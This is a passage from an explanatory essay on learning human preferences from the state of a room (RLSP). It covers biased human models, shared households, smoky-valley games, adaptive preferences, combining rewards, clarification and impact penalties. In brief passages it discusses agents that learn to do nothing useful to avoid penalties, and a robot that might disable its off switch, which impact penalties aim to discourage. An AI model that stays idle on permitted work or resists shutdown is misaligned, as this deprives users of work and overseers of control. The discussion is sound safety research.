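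Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found that small biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward if someone designs them to. But they showed that, under certain assumptions, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Halving the error in the model would then halve the limit on the error in the reward, so research on human behaviour would directly help reward inference. Skalse and Abate object that one of these assumptions is hard to interpret, and that Hong and Bhatia do not establish whether it usually holds.

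*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives a guarantee for learning from people's comparisons when the learner cannot see the full state and has only approximate dynamics. The bias from the learner's mistaken beliefs shrinks roughly with the square root of the error in those beliefs, so reducing the error 100-fold reduces the bias about tenfold. This supports Shah's hope that better knowledge of the world will help. But people in that setting state which of two options they prefer, so the learner doesn't have to infer what they did in the past, as RLSP must.

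*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a person who is slightly mistaken about the goal of a task, or who behaves more randomly or less randomly than the learner expects. With enough data, the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the person does. The proof assumes that a reward close to the true one explains the person's behaviour in every environment. Someone who slightly overvalues carpets meets this condition. A hyperbolic discounter may not, because a tempting reward nearby can completely change that person's behaviour in one room and have no effect in another.

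This is fairly reassuring for the vase, because the robot only needs to get the sign of one weight right, and most plausible models of Alice give the same sign. The theorems are a stronger reason not to infer a long list of weights and optimise their sum.

### Choosing something without preferring it

Even a person who makes no mistakes may choose something other than what they would most like. Economists have long inferred preferences from choices, an approach known as revealed preference. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this an acceptable approximation in many cases, but note that people who fail to achieve a goal they could have achieved did not necessarily want to fail.

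The economist Amartya Sen made a different objection in *Rational Fools* (1977). He argued that people sometimes act from commitment, doing what they think is right even when another option would leave them better off. In a story he tells, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy to choose takes the large apple, and the second complains that this is unfair because he would have taken the small one. The first replies that the second has nothing to complain about, since he got the small one. An observer who inferred preferences from choices would have to agree with the first boy, but the second wanted the large apple and would have taken the small one out of politeness.

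Alice's vase may be intact for a similar reason. Perhaps it belongs to her landlord and she finds it ugly, but thinks it would be wrong to break someone else's property. The robot should still take the detour, so Sen's objection doesn't undermine the conclusion about what to leave alone. Conclusions about what to bring about are less safe, because the robot might wrongly infer that Alice likes vases and buy her another one.

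### Ask what each want is for

The robot would have less trouble with the moving boxes and the landlord's vase if it knew why Alice wanted things as they were. De Font-Reaulx argues that knowing such reasons also solves a larger problem, which he calls value generalisation. People care about far more than they ever get to demonstrate. For example, he would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. Observers can still predict that he would not want it there, because they know that people value their health and that a scorpion threatens it.

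On his account, most of what people value is a means to something else. Miriam wants a vaccination because she wants to avoid flu and believes that the vaccine will help. Someone who sees her get the injection can infer that she wants to avoid flu, and from that can predict how she would feel about other ways of catching it. An observer who records only that vaccination is rewarding for her cannot make this prediction. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome $o$ as

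$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Here $r(o)$ is the value of the outcome $o$ in itself, and each impact is how much $o$ changes the expected value of some further outcome $x_i$.

For Alice's boxes, $r$ is zero. Suppose being settled in the new flat is worth 20 points to her, and she has a 95% chance of being settled by tomorrow if her things are in boxes and a 20% chance if they aren't. The boxes are worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.20 × 20 = 15 points today. Once she has moved in, they make no difference, so they are worth nothing. A robot that had stored why Alice wanted the boxes would then help her unpack. If it had stored a fixed weight on boxes instead, it would keep protecting them in the new flat.

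This structure reduces how much a robot has to learn from each room, but it doesn't avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Inferring Miriam's fear of flu from her vaccination assumes that she chooses sensible means to her ends, an assumption that behaviour cannot confirm. The robot also has to get the basic values from somewhere, and several ends may explain the same means. For example, Miriam might have been vaccinated because her employer required it.

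De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI system should do when a person wants something because of a false belief. His example is a person who smokes only because they wrongly believe it hardly affects their health. The system could help them smoke, as they want, or act on what they would want if they knew the facts. Alice's weak shelf is an easier case, because the robot can tell her about it before the vase falls.

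## Check whether many people, or no one, produced the state

Even a robot that understands all of Alice's mistakes may misread a home she shares, because RLSP attributes everything in the observed state to one person. When several people each act in their own interest, the result can be something none of them wants. Other features of the world, such as the air, suit people even though nobody arranged them.

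### A smoky valley that nobody likes

A group can end up with an outcome that all its members dislike, as an example with invented numbers shows. Ten households in a valley can heat their homes with wood. A fire gives the household that lights it 3 points, and its smoke takes 1 point from every household, including that one. Whatever the neighbours do, lighting a fire leaves a household 2 points better off. So all ten light fires, and each ends up with 3 − 10 = −7 points. If nobody had lit one, each would have had 0.

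A robot arrives, sees ten smoking chimneys and applies RLSP as if one resident had chosen whether to light each fire. If smoke is the only feature, its best weight is about +1.63 with a standard normal prior, so the robot concludes that people like smoke. Adding a feature for warm houses doesn't solve the problem. Every fire produces one warm house and one unit of smoke, so RLSP can't tell the two apart and gives each a weight of about +1.06.

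The true rewards explain the scene very badly under this model. Each fire lowers the ten households' total reward by 7 points, so a single resident who cared about that total would leave all ten fires burning with a probability of less than one in 10³⁰.

More fires make the error worse. With one household and one fire, RLSP would infer a weight of only about +0.40 on smoke. The other nine households are responding to the same incentive, but RLSP counts each fire as further evidence that people like smoke.

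Economists have a similar problem when they model an economy as one "representative individual". Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, points out that this individual can make the same choices as the group and still have the wrong preferences. In an example Michael Jerison published in 1984, the representative prefers one situation to another, but both people it represents prefer the second. A model can therefore predict a group's choices and still be a bad guide to what would help its members.

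Kirman adds that a representative who fits the group before a policy change may no longer fit it afterwards, because the change affects people differently. This is a particular difficulty for a robot, since its own actions also affect people differently. If it gives electric heaters to half of the valley's residents, it can't use the one imaginary resident who explained ten smoking chimneys to predict what each half will do next, because that resident represents both halves as one.

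### Whose effort left the trace

Effort shows that somebody had a reason to produce a result, but the person who made the effort may not be the one who wanted the result. Suppose a cleaner polishes Alice's silver every Friday because Alice wants it to shine and the cleaner wants the wages. A robot that assumes the cleaner acts only on a liking for certain objects will wrongly infer that the cleaner loves polished silver. The robot needs to know about the job to work out who wants what.

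People who cannot act may leave no trace of their wishes. Suppose Alice's father, who uses a wheelchair, moves in and finds the plates on a high shelf. Alice made an effort to put them there, so their position is evidence of what she wants, but not of what her father wants, because he could not have moved them. A robot that treats the household as one person would interpret his inaction as agreement.

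Differences in money have the same effect on a larger scale, since people with more to spend have more influence on what gets built and sold. Jerison (2023), in *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*, proves that a single consumer's preferences can account for everything an economy buys even if the economy's income distribution is not optimal under any social welfare function (a rule for combining everyone's welfare into one score). So even if one set of preferences explains a town perfectly, the robot can't conclude that the town serves its residents well by any such rule.

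### What a model of several people must infer

To avoid inventing one resident, the robot would have to give each person $i$ a separate set of weights $\theta_i$. RLSP's likelihood would then become

$$P(s_0 \mid \theta_1, \dots, \theta_n) = \sum_{\tau} P(s_{-T}) \prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \prod_i \pi^i_t(a^i_t \mid s_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the combination of everyone's actions at time $t$ and $\pi^i$ is person $i$'s policy. The model also has to include what each person is able to do, or it will misread Alice's father.

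The policies are harder to work out than Alice's was, because what each person does depends on what they expect the others to do. Modellers usually assume an equilibrium, a combination of policies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. A game can have several equilibria. For example, if everyone in a town drives on the left, each driver has a good reason to do the same, so their behaviour doesn't show that anybody prefers the left.

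Inverse game theory tries to infer several people's rewards from their behaviour. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) models reward as a weighted sum of features, as RLSP does, but with separate weights for each player. It looks for weights that make the observed actions an equilibrium. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes this approach as generally ill-posed when it relies on Nash equilibrium, because different rewards can fit the same behaviour and there may be many equilibria.

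One remedy is quantal response equilibrium, in which every player is Boltzmann-rational and has correct expectations about the others. In the valley, each household then lights its fire 88% of the time, and all ten do so about 28% of the time. The true rewards, which were almost impossible under the one-person model, now explain the smoke quite well. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rewards in two-player games can be identified from this kind of equilibrium under linear assumptions. But those games are zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss, whereas everyone in the valley would gain if all the fires went out.

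Real behaviour may not be an exact equilibrium. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, score a set of rewards by adding up how much each player could gain by changing only their own action. If two of the ten households had left their fires unlit, each could have gained 2 points by lighting one, so the true rewards would score 4, where 0 is a perfect fit. In a simulated market of competing firms, this method stayed accurate with noisy and inconsistent data, while earlier methods gave degenerate estimates.

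The valley has a further problem that better fitting cannot solve. A household's decision depends only on the difference between the warmth it gains and the cost of its own smoke. All three valleys in this table would look the same:

| Value of a fire to its own household | Effect of each fire's smoke on every household | Gain from lighting a fire | Each household's total if all ten burn |
|---|---|---|---|
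| 3 | −1 | 2 | −7 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | +1 | 2 | 11 |

Even with the right model of the game, the robot can't tell from the fires whether the residents dislike the smoke or enjoy it. It would need evidence of what they do about other people's smoke. Sealing windows on still days, for instance, takes effort, and residents who liked smoke would be unlikely to do it.

The robot could also intervene. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), an observer learns what players want by offering payments and sending signals, without assuming that they have reached an equilibrium. In the valley, paying households to put out their own fires would not distinguish the three versions, because in each one any household would do it for slightly more than 2 points. The robot could instead ask what a household would pay to have the other nine fires put out. A household would pay up to 9 points in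 the first version and nothing in the other two. To tell the second version from the third, the robot could ask whether a household would pay to keep those fires burning, which only a household in the third would do.

All these methods observe people's actions, but a single state often shows only the combined result, so a model of a shared kitchen would also have to infer who did what. Ten people with five possible actions each have almost ten million combinations of actions at every step. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) explains that such growth makes large games intractable in general, but games with a compact description can remain manageable. The valley has 1,024 combinations of lit and unlit fires, but the calculation is easy because two numbers describe all the rewards. Even so, the robot can't determine both numbers from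 the smoke.

### When more people make the inference easier

Evidence from several people can also help if they have different aims but avoid the same things. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling an environment as the work of many people who have different tasks but share the same "frame" conditions, such as not breaking vases. The robot could then distinguish the tasks from the frame conditions, because only the tasks would vary. Shah and Krasheninnikov add that one person whose task changes over time could serve the same purpose.

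Suppose Alice goes round the vase, either because people in this house avoid it or because she has a private reason, such as liking the carpet on the other route. Give the shared explanation a prior probability of 50%, and suppose that if it is false, each person has a 20% chance of having a private reason for a detour. Alice's detour raises the probability of the shared explanation to 83%. If two flatmates on different errands also go round the vase, it rises to 99%, because three people are unlikely to all have unrelated reasons for the same detour.

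This only works if the private reasons are unrelated. In the valley, ten households had the same selfish reason to light a fire, so their agreement was no evidence of whether they liked smoke. Ten cold chimneys on a winter night would be much more informative. Without a shared rule, each household leaves its fire unlit about 12% of the time, so the chance of all ten doing so is less than one in a billion.

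In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built simulated agents that use this reasoning. The agents gather apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Possible norms include cleaning the river when it is more than 30% polluted and not emptying the orchard. An agent becomes more confident in a norm when other agents obey it at some cost to themselves, and it combines these observations across the group. Newcomers learned the norms with orders of magnitude less experience than earlier methods needed to learn from punishment by trial and error.

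To keep the inference manageable, each agent assumes that all the others already know the norms. This assumption can partly create the shared norms it presupposes, since groups that began with different beliefs converged on common norms by watching one another and trying out tentative rules. A restraint that everyone observes may therefore reflect what people think others expect, even if nobody particularly wants it. Knowing about the restraint is still useful to a robot that has to operate among those people.

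Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, tested whether varied tasks help to identify a shared constraint. Their method is given each demonstrator's goal and looks for actions that would serve that goal but that the demonstrator avoids. With only one task, it tends to forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to learn from expert routes where the walls of a maze were. It could pass through the walls but was supposed to avoid them. Using data from one task, it inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks, but using data from all ten, it approximately recovered the maze.

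Identifying a constraint completely takes much more. Kim and colleagues prove that it can be done with as many suitably different expert policies as there are pairs of states and actions, which is 400 for a room with 100 squares and four actions. They consider this goal unnecessarily strict, because a robot that will do similar tasks only needs to know the constraint in the places it is likely to go.

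People may also share a limit that can't be expressed as a shared reward. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove that two people can obey the same constraint even though no single penalty, added to both of their rewards, would explain their behaviour. Suppose two neighbours may each play loud music for at most three hours a day. One values an hour of music at 10 points and the other at 2, and both stop after three hours. Any penalty large enough to stop the first from wanting to play all day, which is at least 10 points an hour, would keep the second from playing at all. The weights in RLSP are penalties of this kind, which suggests that the shared part should sometimes be a limit instead.

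Lindner and colleagues' method treats any mixture of the demonstrated behaviours as safe and everything else as potentially unsafe. It doesn't require knowing what the demonstrators wanted, and it learned safe driving in a simulator. Kim and colleagues object that a robot restricted to mixing old behaviours may perform very badly on a new task. Neither group's method has to reconstruct behaviour from a single state, which gives both an initial advantage over RLSP.

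### Quasars and the air

A quasar is the extremely bright centre of a distant galaxy, and people can't affect it. Quasars would look the same whatever people wanted, so the robot learns no more from them than from the dust on the vase. RLSP would leave the weight on quasars at zero, the same weight it would give to something people don't care about. Confusing the two is harmless as long as the robot can't affect quasars either. It could do harm in the case of the Moon, because nobody could alter its face for almost all of history, yet plenty of people would object if a machine did.

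The air is a harder case because people care about it a great deal. Shah and colleagues point out that the atmosphere contains the oxygen we need "in spite of human action", so RLSP would not infer that we want it there. The air suits us without anyone working to improve it because humans evolved to breathe what was available.

For carbon dioxide, the method may infer the opposite of what people want. Burning fuel has raised the amount in the atmosphere, and a robot that treats humanity as one person could conclude that people intended the rise. This is the same problem as with wood smoke, but on a global scale. People wanted heat, transport and electricity, and each person bore only a tiny share of the harm from their own emissions.

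People do make an effort to get oxygen when it runs short. Divers carry it in tanks, hospitals give it to patients and mines have ventilation shafts. A robot could learn from these cases that oxygen matters, because the supply depends on what people do. To apply that conclusion to the whole atmosphere, it would need to know why divers want oxygen as well as see that they carry it.

### When people come to want what they have

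Human wishes can also adapt to the world within a single lifetime. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster named this process after the fable of a hungry fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He defines an adaptive preference as one that has adjusted to what is possible, without the person intending it. Richard Holton notes in his preface to the 2016 edition that the fable is a slightly inaccurate illustration, because the fox makes a mistake about the grapes. A fox that stopped wanting them would make no mistake, and its desires would fit the world.

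People adapt to their circumstances, so their contentment is weak evidence that anyone has improved the world. Suppose 90% of people who have rearranged their kitchens are content with them, compared with 20% of people who haven't. If Alice is content, she has probably rearranged hers, because people who have are 4.5 times as likely to be content. But if three quarters of the discontented people in each group get used to their kitchens, the figures rise to 97.5% and 80%, and people who have rearranged are only about 1.2 times as likely to be content.

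It also weakens the argument for leaving things alone. In the book's title chapter, Elster asks why people's wants should determine a choice if the available options have already shaped those wants. The fox thinks the grapes are sour, so by its own account it loses nothing if someone keeps them from it, but it thinks so only because it expected to go without them. Holton observes that in the extreme case, people adapt so completely that any outcome would satisfy them. Their preferences would then support any change just as well as they support the status quo.

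There is some evidence that people adapt quickly. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes studies by the psychologist Kristin Laurin, who found that attitudes towards Donald Trump tended to become more favourable as soon as his presidency began. Laurin attributes this to people making the best of a reality they dislike. The strength of the effect varies. The Association's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that support for abortion rights in the United States rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, while the legalisation of same-sex marriage produced a smaller shift. These shifts may also have other causes, such as public debate.

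Adaptation can worsen the effects of unequal power, since people with few options may leave fewer traces and ask for less. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, describes a study of British people born in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. But Robeyns also cites a review that found only limited support for the adaptation argument, and warns that outsiders may mistake a practical obstacle for a change in what someone wants. If Alice's father said he was happy with the high shelf, a robot that ignored him could be making that mistake, but he might also have grown tired of asking.

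### In one home and at large scale

A household robot has to deal with shared spaces and unequal power from its first day. A sink may be full of dishes that nobody wants there because each flatmate is waiting for another to wash up, and the person who arranged the kitchen may not be the person who finds it hardest to use. Adaptive preferences also matter in the home, mainly when the robot takes a lack of complaints as a reason to change nothing. Quasars don't matter to a household robot, and Shah and colleagues consider the oxygen problem of limited relevance to one, though possibly important for more capable systems. A system that manages a region's energy supply, for example, would have to take the air into account.

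The number of robots matters as well as the power of each one. A robot that correctly inferred its own household's wishes would light the fire, because that leaves the household 2 points better off, but ten such robots would fill the valley with smoke.

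## Decide how the agent should act on what it inferred

Suppose that Alice lives alone, that her room reflects what she wants, and that RLSP has found a good set of weights. The robot still has to decide how to use them. If it only maximises the inferred reward, it will probably do nothing, because the inferred reward usually rates the observed state very highly and standing still keeps the robot in that state. This tendency to favour the world as the robot found it is called status quo bias. Alice's instructions usually conflict with this bias, because she gives them when she wants something to change.

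Agents that learn from penalties can end up equally idle. *RLVP* (2026) describes a training method that rewards an agent for finishing its task and penalises bad steps along the way. When trained with the penalty alone, the agent learned to avoid it by doing nothing useful and failed the task in every run. The paper calls this the inaction trap. It advises using the reward for the outcome to get the agent to act, and the penalty only to guide how it acts. Alice's request could likewise get her robot to act, but someone has to decide how much the request should count.

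### Add the two rewards

In their tests, Shah and colleagues added the inferred reward to the specified one:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\, \theta_{\text{spec}}$$

The number λ (lambda) sets the weight of the request. In the two-step vase example, a broken vase had a weight of −0.73. Suppose the robot has five steps left. The direct path breaks the vase at once and leaves time for three steps at the purple door, while the detour leaves time for one. The broken vase lowers the reward by 0.73 on each of the five steps, or 3.65 in total, and the two extra steps at the door add λ each. The robot therefore takes the detour only if 2λ is less than 3.65, so λ must be below about 1.8.

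The robot cannot infer from the room whether λ should be 1 or 3. Shah and colleagues could tune λ because they had written the true reward themselves, but nobody has Alice's true reward. The threshold also depends on the designer's choice of prior. With a prior twice as wide, the same intact vase gives a weight of about −1.41, and the robot goes round for any λ up to about 3.5.

Shah and colleagues also tried a seemingly more principled method, centring the prior for Alice's weights on the specified reward so that RLSP's answer already combines the specified and inferred rewards. But using this prior means assuming that Alice was already pursuing roughly what she now asks the robot to do. That is usually wrong, since she is asking the robot to change a state she has already arranged to suit herself. Yet the prior has to favour the specified reward, or the robot would ignore her request. The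 method therefore hides the conflict between the two rewards in the prior without resolving it.

The two methods performed very similarly in the vase, train and battery worlds, with some evidence that adding the rewards was slightly more robust. The similarity is unsurprising for the vase, because Alice's request gives broken vases a weight of zero, so both methods start from the same guess about them. Adding has the practical advantage that it still works when the two rewards use different features.

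The agent can also rank its goals instead of weighing them. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes earlier work by Saisubramanian and colleagues in which the agent puts the task first but reduces side effects as long as the loss to the task stays within an allowance called slack. In the example, the agent needs a slack of at least two steps at the door to take the detour. Alice probably doesn't know what λ should be, but she can say that she doesn't mind waiting another minute. The paper's own agent reverses the order, first ruling out unacceptable harm to the person in its care and then pursuing its own objective with the remaining actions. This rule is reasonable for protecting Alice, but too strict for protecting a vase.

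### Keep her restraint and drop her errand

The inferred reward includes what Alice was doing as well as what she was careful not to do. Suppose she had walked to the black door, so RLSP gives a weight of 0.5 to standing there, and the robot starts at that door. Its options over five steps are now worth:

| Option | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Stay at the black door | 2.5 |
| Take the detour to the purple door | λ |
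| Take the direct path over the vase | 3λ − 3.65 |

The detour beats staying put only if λ is above 2.5, and it beats the direct path only if λ is below about 1.8, so no value of λ produces the right behaviour. The robot stays at the black door if λ is below about 2.05 and breaks the vase if λ is higher. If the robot ignored the black door, any positive λ up to 1.8 would work.

Shah and colleagues suggest splitting the inferred reward for this reason. One part would hold Alice's task, such as going to the black door, and the other would hold the frame conditions, such as not breaking vases. The robot would then maximise

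$$\theta_{\text{frame}} + \lambda\, \theta_{\text{spec}}$$

They did not build this. They proposed making the split by looking for what stays the same while people's tasks vary, which requires evidence from more than one task.

Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) tested a split of this kind in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*. They gave the learner each task's reward and had it learn from demonstrations a shared "common-sense" reward for how to behave during any task. Unlike a hard constraint, such a reward can mildly penalize behavior such as wasting electricity. The tests used a simulated robot arm, and in one version the "common sense" was just to move at a certain speed.

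When the reward was learned from a single task with a fixed target, the robot that trained alongside it moved at the right speed, but a new robot trained from scratch on the finished reward did not, even on the same task. New robots trained on a reward from one type of task reached 82–93% of the target speed on that type but only 20–50% on four others. Training on a variety of tasks together produced a reward that also worked on new tasks.

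Alice's robot has a harder problem because it knows its own task but has to guess hers, and it sees one room instead of thousands of demonstrations. The split also has a drawback. In the apple world, the robot's whole task came from the inferred reward, so a robot that kept only the frame conditions would have picked no apples. Shah and colleagues are unsure whether that would be a loss, because a robot that takes on inferred tasks may do them instead of the one Alice gave it.

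### Treat the inference as a first guess

The robot broke the far-away vase because it treated weak evidence as proof that Alice was indifferent. If it kept a probability for every set of weights, it could use later evidence to determine whether she was. Shah and colleagues add that it could look for features where strong evidence conflicts with the request, and raise those with Alice.

The obvious way to add later evidence is to multiply likelihoods, as in Bayes' rule. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) explains why this can go badly wrong when one of the models of human behaviour is mistaken. In the paper's example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have said "toast" to impress her friends, or she may eat cake in moments of weakness.

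Suppose that a person who wants toast has a 99% chance of saying so and a 0.1% chance of eating this much cake, while a person who wants cake has a 0.1% chance of saying they want toast and a 99% chance of eating this much cake. A third hypothesis, that Alice wants porridge, gives each piece of evidence a probability of 5%. With equal priors, porridge is the most probable at about 56%, although nothing she said or did suggests it. This happens because the other two hypotheses each give one piece of evidence a probability of only 0.1%.

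Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend that an agent become less certain when its sources conflict. In their example, an assistant must book one of four flights, which cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take nine, five, two and one hours respectively. Alice asks for the shortest flight, but she has usually chosen cheap ones. From her request, the assistant infers weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, and from her past choices, −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. Adding these gives −10 for each, which selects the $2 flight. That may be a fair compromise, but it is not the best flight under either set of weights, and adding them hides the uncertainty about what Alice wants. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would instead have the assistant treat every trade-off between the two sets as possible, so that any of the four flights might be right, and check with Alice before booking.

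A robot cannot put off all its work until it is certain what people want. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say nobody would be happy with a household robot that had to learn how they want their walls painted before it would bake a cake. They suggest that the robot start on a plan but pause before any action that would destroy an option it might later need. In the vase room, it would head for the purple door and stop short of the vase.

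The specified reward can also be a first guess. Inverse reward design treats a designer's reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, on the assumption that it produced good behaviour in the training environment. Shah has suggested using this method during training to get a range of plausible rewards, then using that range as RLSP's prior when the robot enters a real home. This combination is hard to test because the standard test worlds for inverse reward design have no history of people arranging them.

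### Ask when the answer is worth the trouble

A question is useful if the answer might change what the robot does. Suppose the robot loses 10 points for breaking a vase Alice cares about, none for breaking one she doesn't, and 2 for taking a detour. In the hand calculation, the probability that Alice cares was 0.87 for the vase in her path and 0.5 for the one in the alcove.

| | Vase in her path | Vase in the alcove |
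|---|---|---|
| Take the direct path | −8.7 | −5 |
| Take the detour | −2 | −2 |
| Ask, then choose | −1.74 | −1 |
| Most that the question is worth | 0.26 | 1 |

If annoying Alice with a question loses half a point, the robot should ask about the vase in the alcove but walk round the other one without asking, because it has already learned enough about that one from the room.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the same reasoning to assistants built on language models. Their system, REVOIR, keeps several weighted guesses about what the user wants. For each question it might ask, it simulates the user's answers, works out how much better it could then act, and subtracts the cost to the user of reading and replying. It asks only if

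$$V^{\text{ask}} > V^{\text{act}}$$

where the two sides are the expected values of asking and of acting at once. $V^{\text{act}}$ includes what the system would learn if the user corrected it afterwards. When users could correct answers to ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked less and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods in that comparison needed more. A household robot could make a similar distinction. Alice can easily move a mug from the wrong shelf, but she can't correct a broken vase.

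Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen, where each user had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than a system that always asked. But language models played the users, and real people may be less patient or less clear. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, and in the kitchen it had to ask everything before it started work. A robot that notices a vase on its way to the door would need to ask in the middle of a task.

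General reasoning ability does not seem to make up for this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they had more time to think, apparently because they used the time to improve their answers. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained agents on examples of what not to do, and no version learned to ask which contact the user meant when a request was ambiguous. The paper concludes that agents need positive examples of asking.

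### Penalise every large effect instead

A designer could also skip the inference and discourage the robot from having large effects of any kind. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both do this by comparing the results of the robot's actions with what would have happened if it had done nothing.

Relative reachability measures how much harder it has become to reach other states:

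$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{x} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the state after doing nothing, $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, and $R(s; x)$ is how easily the robot can get from $s$ to $x$. In the simplest version, $R$ is 1 if the robot can ever get there and 0 if it can't. Suppose a room has 100 positions, a vase that is whole or broken, and a battery that is fresh or used, which makes 400 states. Breaking the vase puts 200 of them out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. Using the battery also puts 200 out of reach and has the same penalty, even if Alice wants the battery used and the vase kept whole, because the formula doesn't take her preferences into account.

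The reward for the task has to distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* gives the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A penalty of the right size outweighs the second or two that the robot saves by walking through a vase, but not the value of the omelette. This works when Alice asked for the omelette, but it doesn't help with a wanted change that she forgot to mention, such as a new battery for the train.

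Attainable utility preservation comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. It gives the robot a set of extra reward functions $R_i$ and penalises any action $a$ that changes how well the robot could pursue them, compared with doing nothing ($\varnothing$):

$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

$Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most reward the robot could expect to earn under $R_i$ after taking action $a$. Suppose one extra reward is for an intact vase and another is for standing by the window. If the robot does nothing, it could still earn 10 from the first and 8 from the second. Breaking the vase reduces the 10 to 0 and leaves the 8 unchanged, so the penalty is 10. The method divides this penalty by the total of 18 to get about 0.56, multiplies that by a chosen weight, and subtracts the product from the task reward.

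The extra rewards don't have to resemble what Alice wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random in gridworlds, and five were enough for the agent to behave well. This works because goals overlap. A robot that has jammed a crate into a corner has made many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one Alice has.

The vertical bars in the formula mean that the robot also loses points for becoming more capable. Turner and colleagues chose this to discourage the robot from disabling its off switch. If an idle robot expects someone to switch it off, disabling the switch increases what it could earn under almost any reward, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage that. However, the robot also loses points for useful improvements, as *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* points out.

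| Method | What it measures | Wanted changes that it discourages | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | States that are harder to reach than if the robot had done nothing | Irreversible ones, such as using a battery | The dynamics and a definition of doing nothing |
| Attainable utility preservation | Change in the robot's ability to pursue other rewards | Any that make the robot much more or less capable | A do-nothing action and some extra rewards |
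| RLSP | Features that Alice seems to have favoured or avoided | Those that depart from the state she left, such as unpacking her boxes | The dynamics, good features and a person who has been acting there |

Doing nothing can be hard to define. If the robot is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the penalty would not count coffee the robot spills. The penalties are also narrow in whose options they protect. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* observes that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. A robot with long arms loses no options by putting the plates on a high shelf, even if Alice's father can no longer reach them.

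*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* makes the opposite criticism of Shah and colleagues' method, RLSP. It classes RLSP among methods that compare the world with its starting state, and expects it to interfere with changes that other people make. A penalty of that kind failed in a simulated sushi restaurant, where the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a hungry customer from eating it. The criticism is partly right. The robot that guards Alice's moving boxes from the movers does interfere this way, but RLSP doesn't try to freeze everything that moves, since it ignored the position of the toy train. Shah expects RLSP to fail in the worlds that researchers built to test side-effect penalties, because no person has been arranging them. He doesn't mind, since people do arrange real homes.

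Shah thinks an impact measure should prevent catastrophe, still let the agent do what people want, and not depend on any particular set of values. He doubts that penalties on impact can do all three. A small penalty would allow a catastrophe, a large one would prevent useful work, and he worries that a penalty in between would do both. RLSP gives up independence from human values so that it can allow the changes people want, and it doesn't aim to prevent catastrophe. Shah's goal was to avoid some bad outcomes and learn more about people's preferences without giving them extra work. When a reader asked what would prevent a catastrophe in a system that used RLSP, he suggested that it might follow human norms and so do nothing too extreme, but he admitted that he had no full account of how the idea would make AI safe.

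### Why the inferred reward should not be the final goal

Shah also advises against giving a powerful system the inferred reward as its ultimate goal. He argues that without a good model of human mistakes, the system cannot do better than people have done, so it will mostly try to leave the world as it is. Suppose Alice has always grown her tomatoes in a corner too dark for them to ripen. A robot using a model that allows only for random errors will infer that she doesn't much want ripe tomatoes. Because the model accounts for random slips, the robot could do what Alice already does more consistently, but it would have no reason to move the plants.

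One alternative is to collect far more evidence. A reader asked Shah how his idea compared with using devices to record many people's behaviour for months or years, then applying inverse reinforcement learning to the data. Shah answered that a year of recordings should beat RLSP with a one-year horizon, because the recordings contain much more data. The reader replied that the fair comparison was between equal budgets. Lengthening RLSP's horizon might take far fewer resources than recording people for longer, and extra recordings eventually add little.

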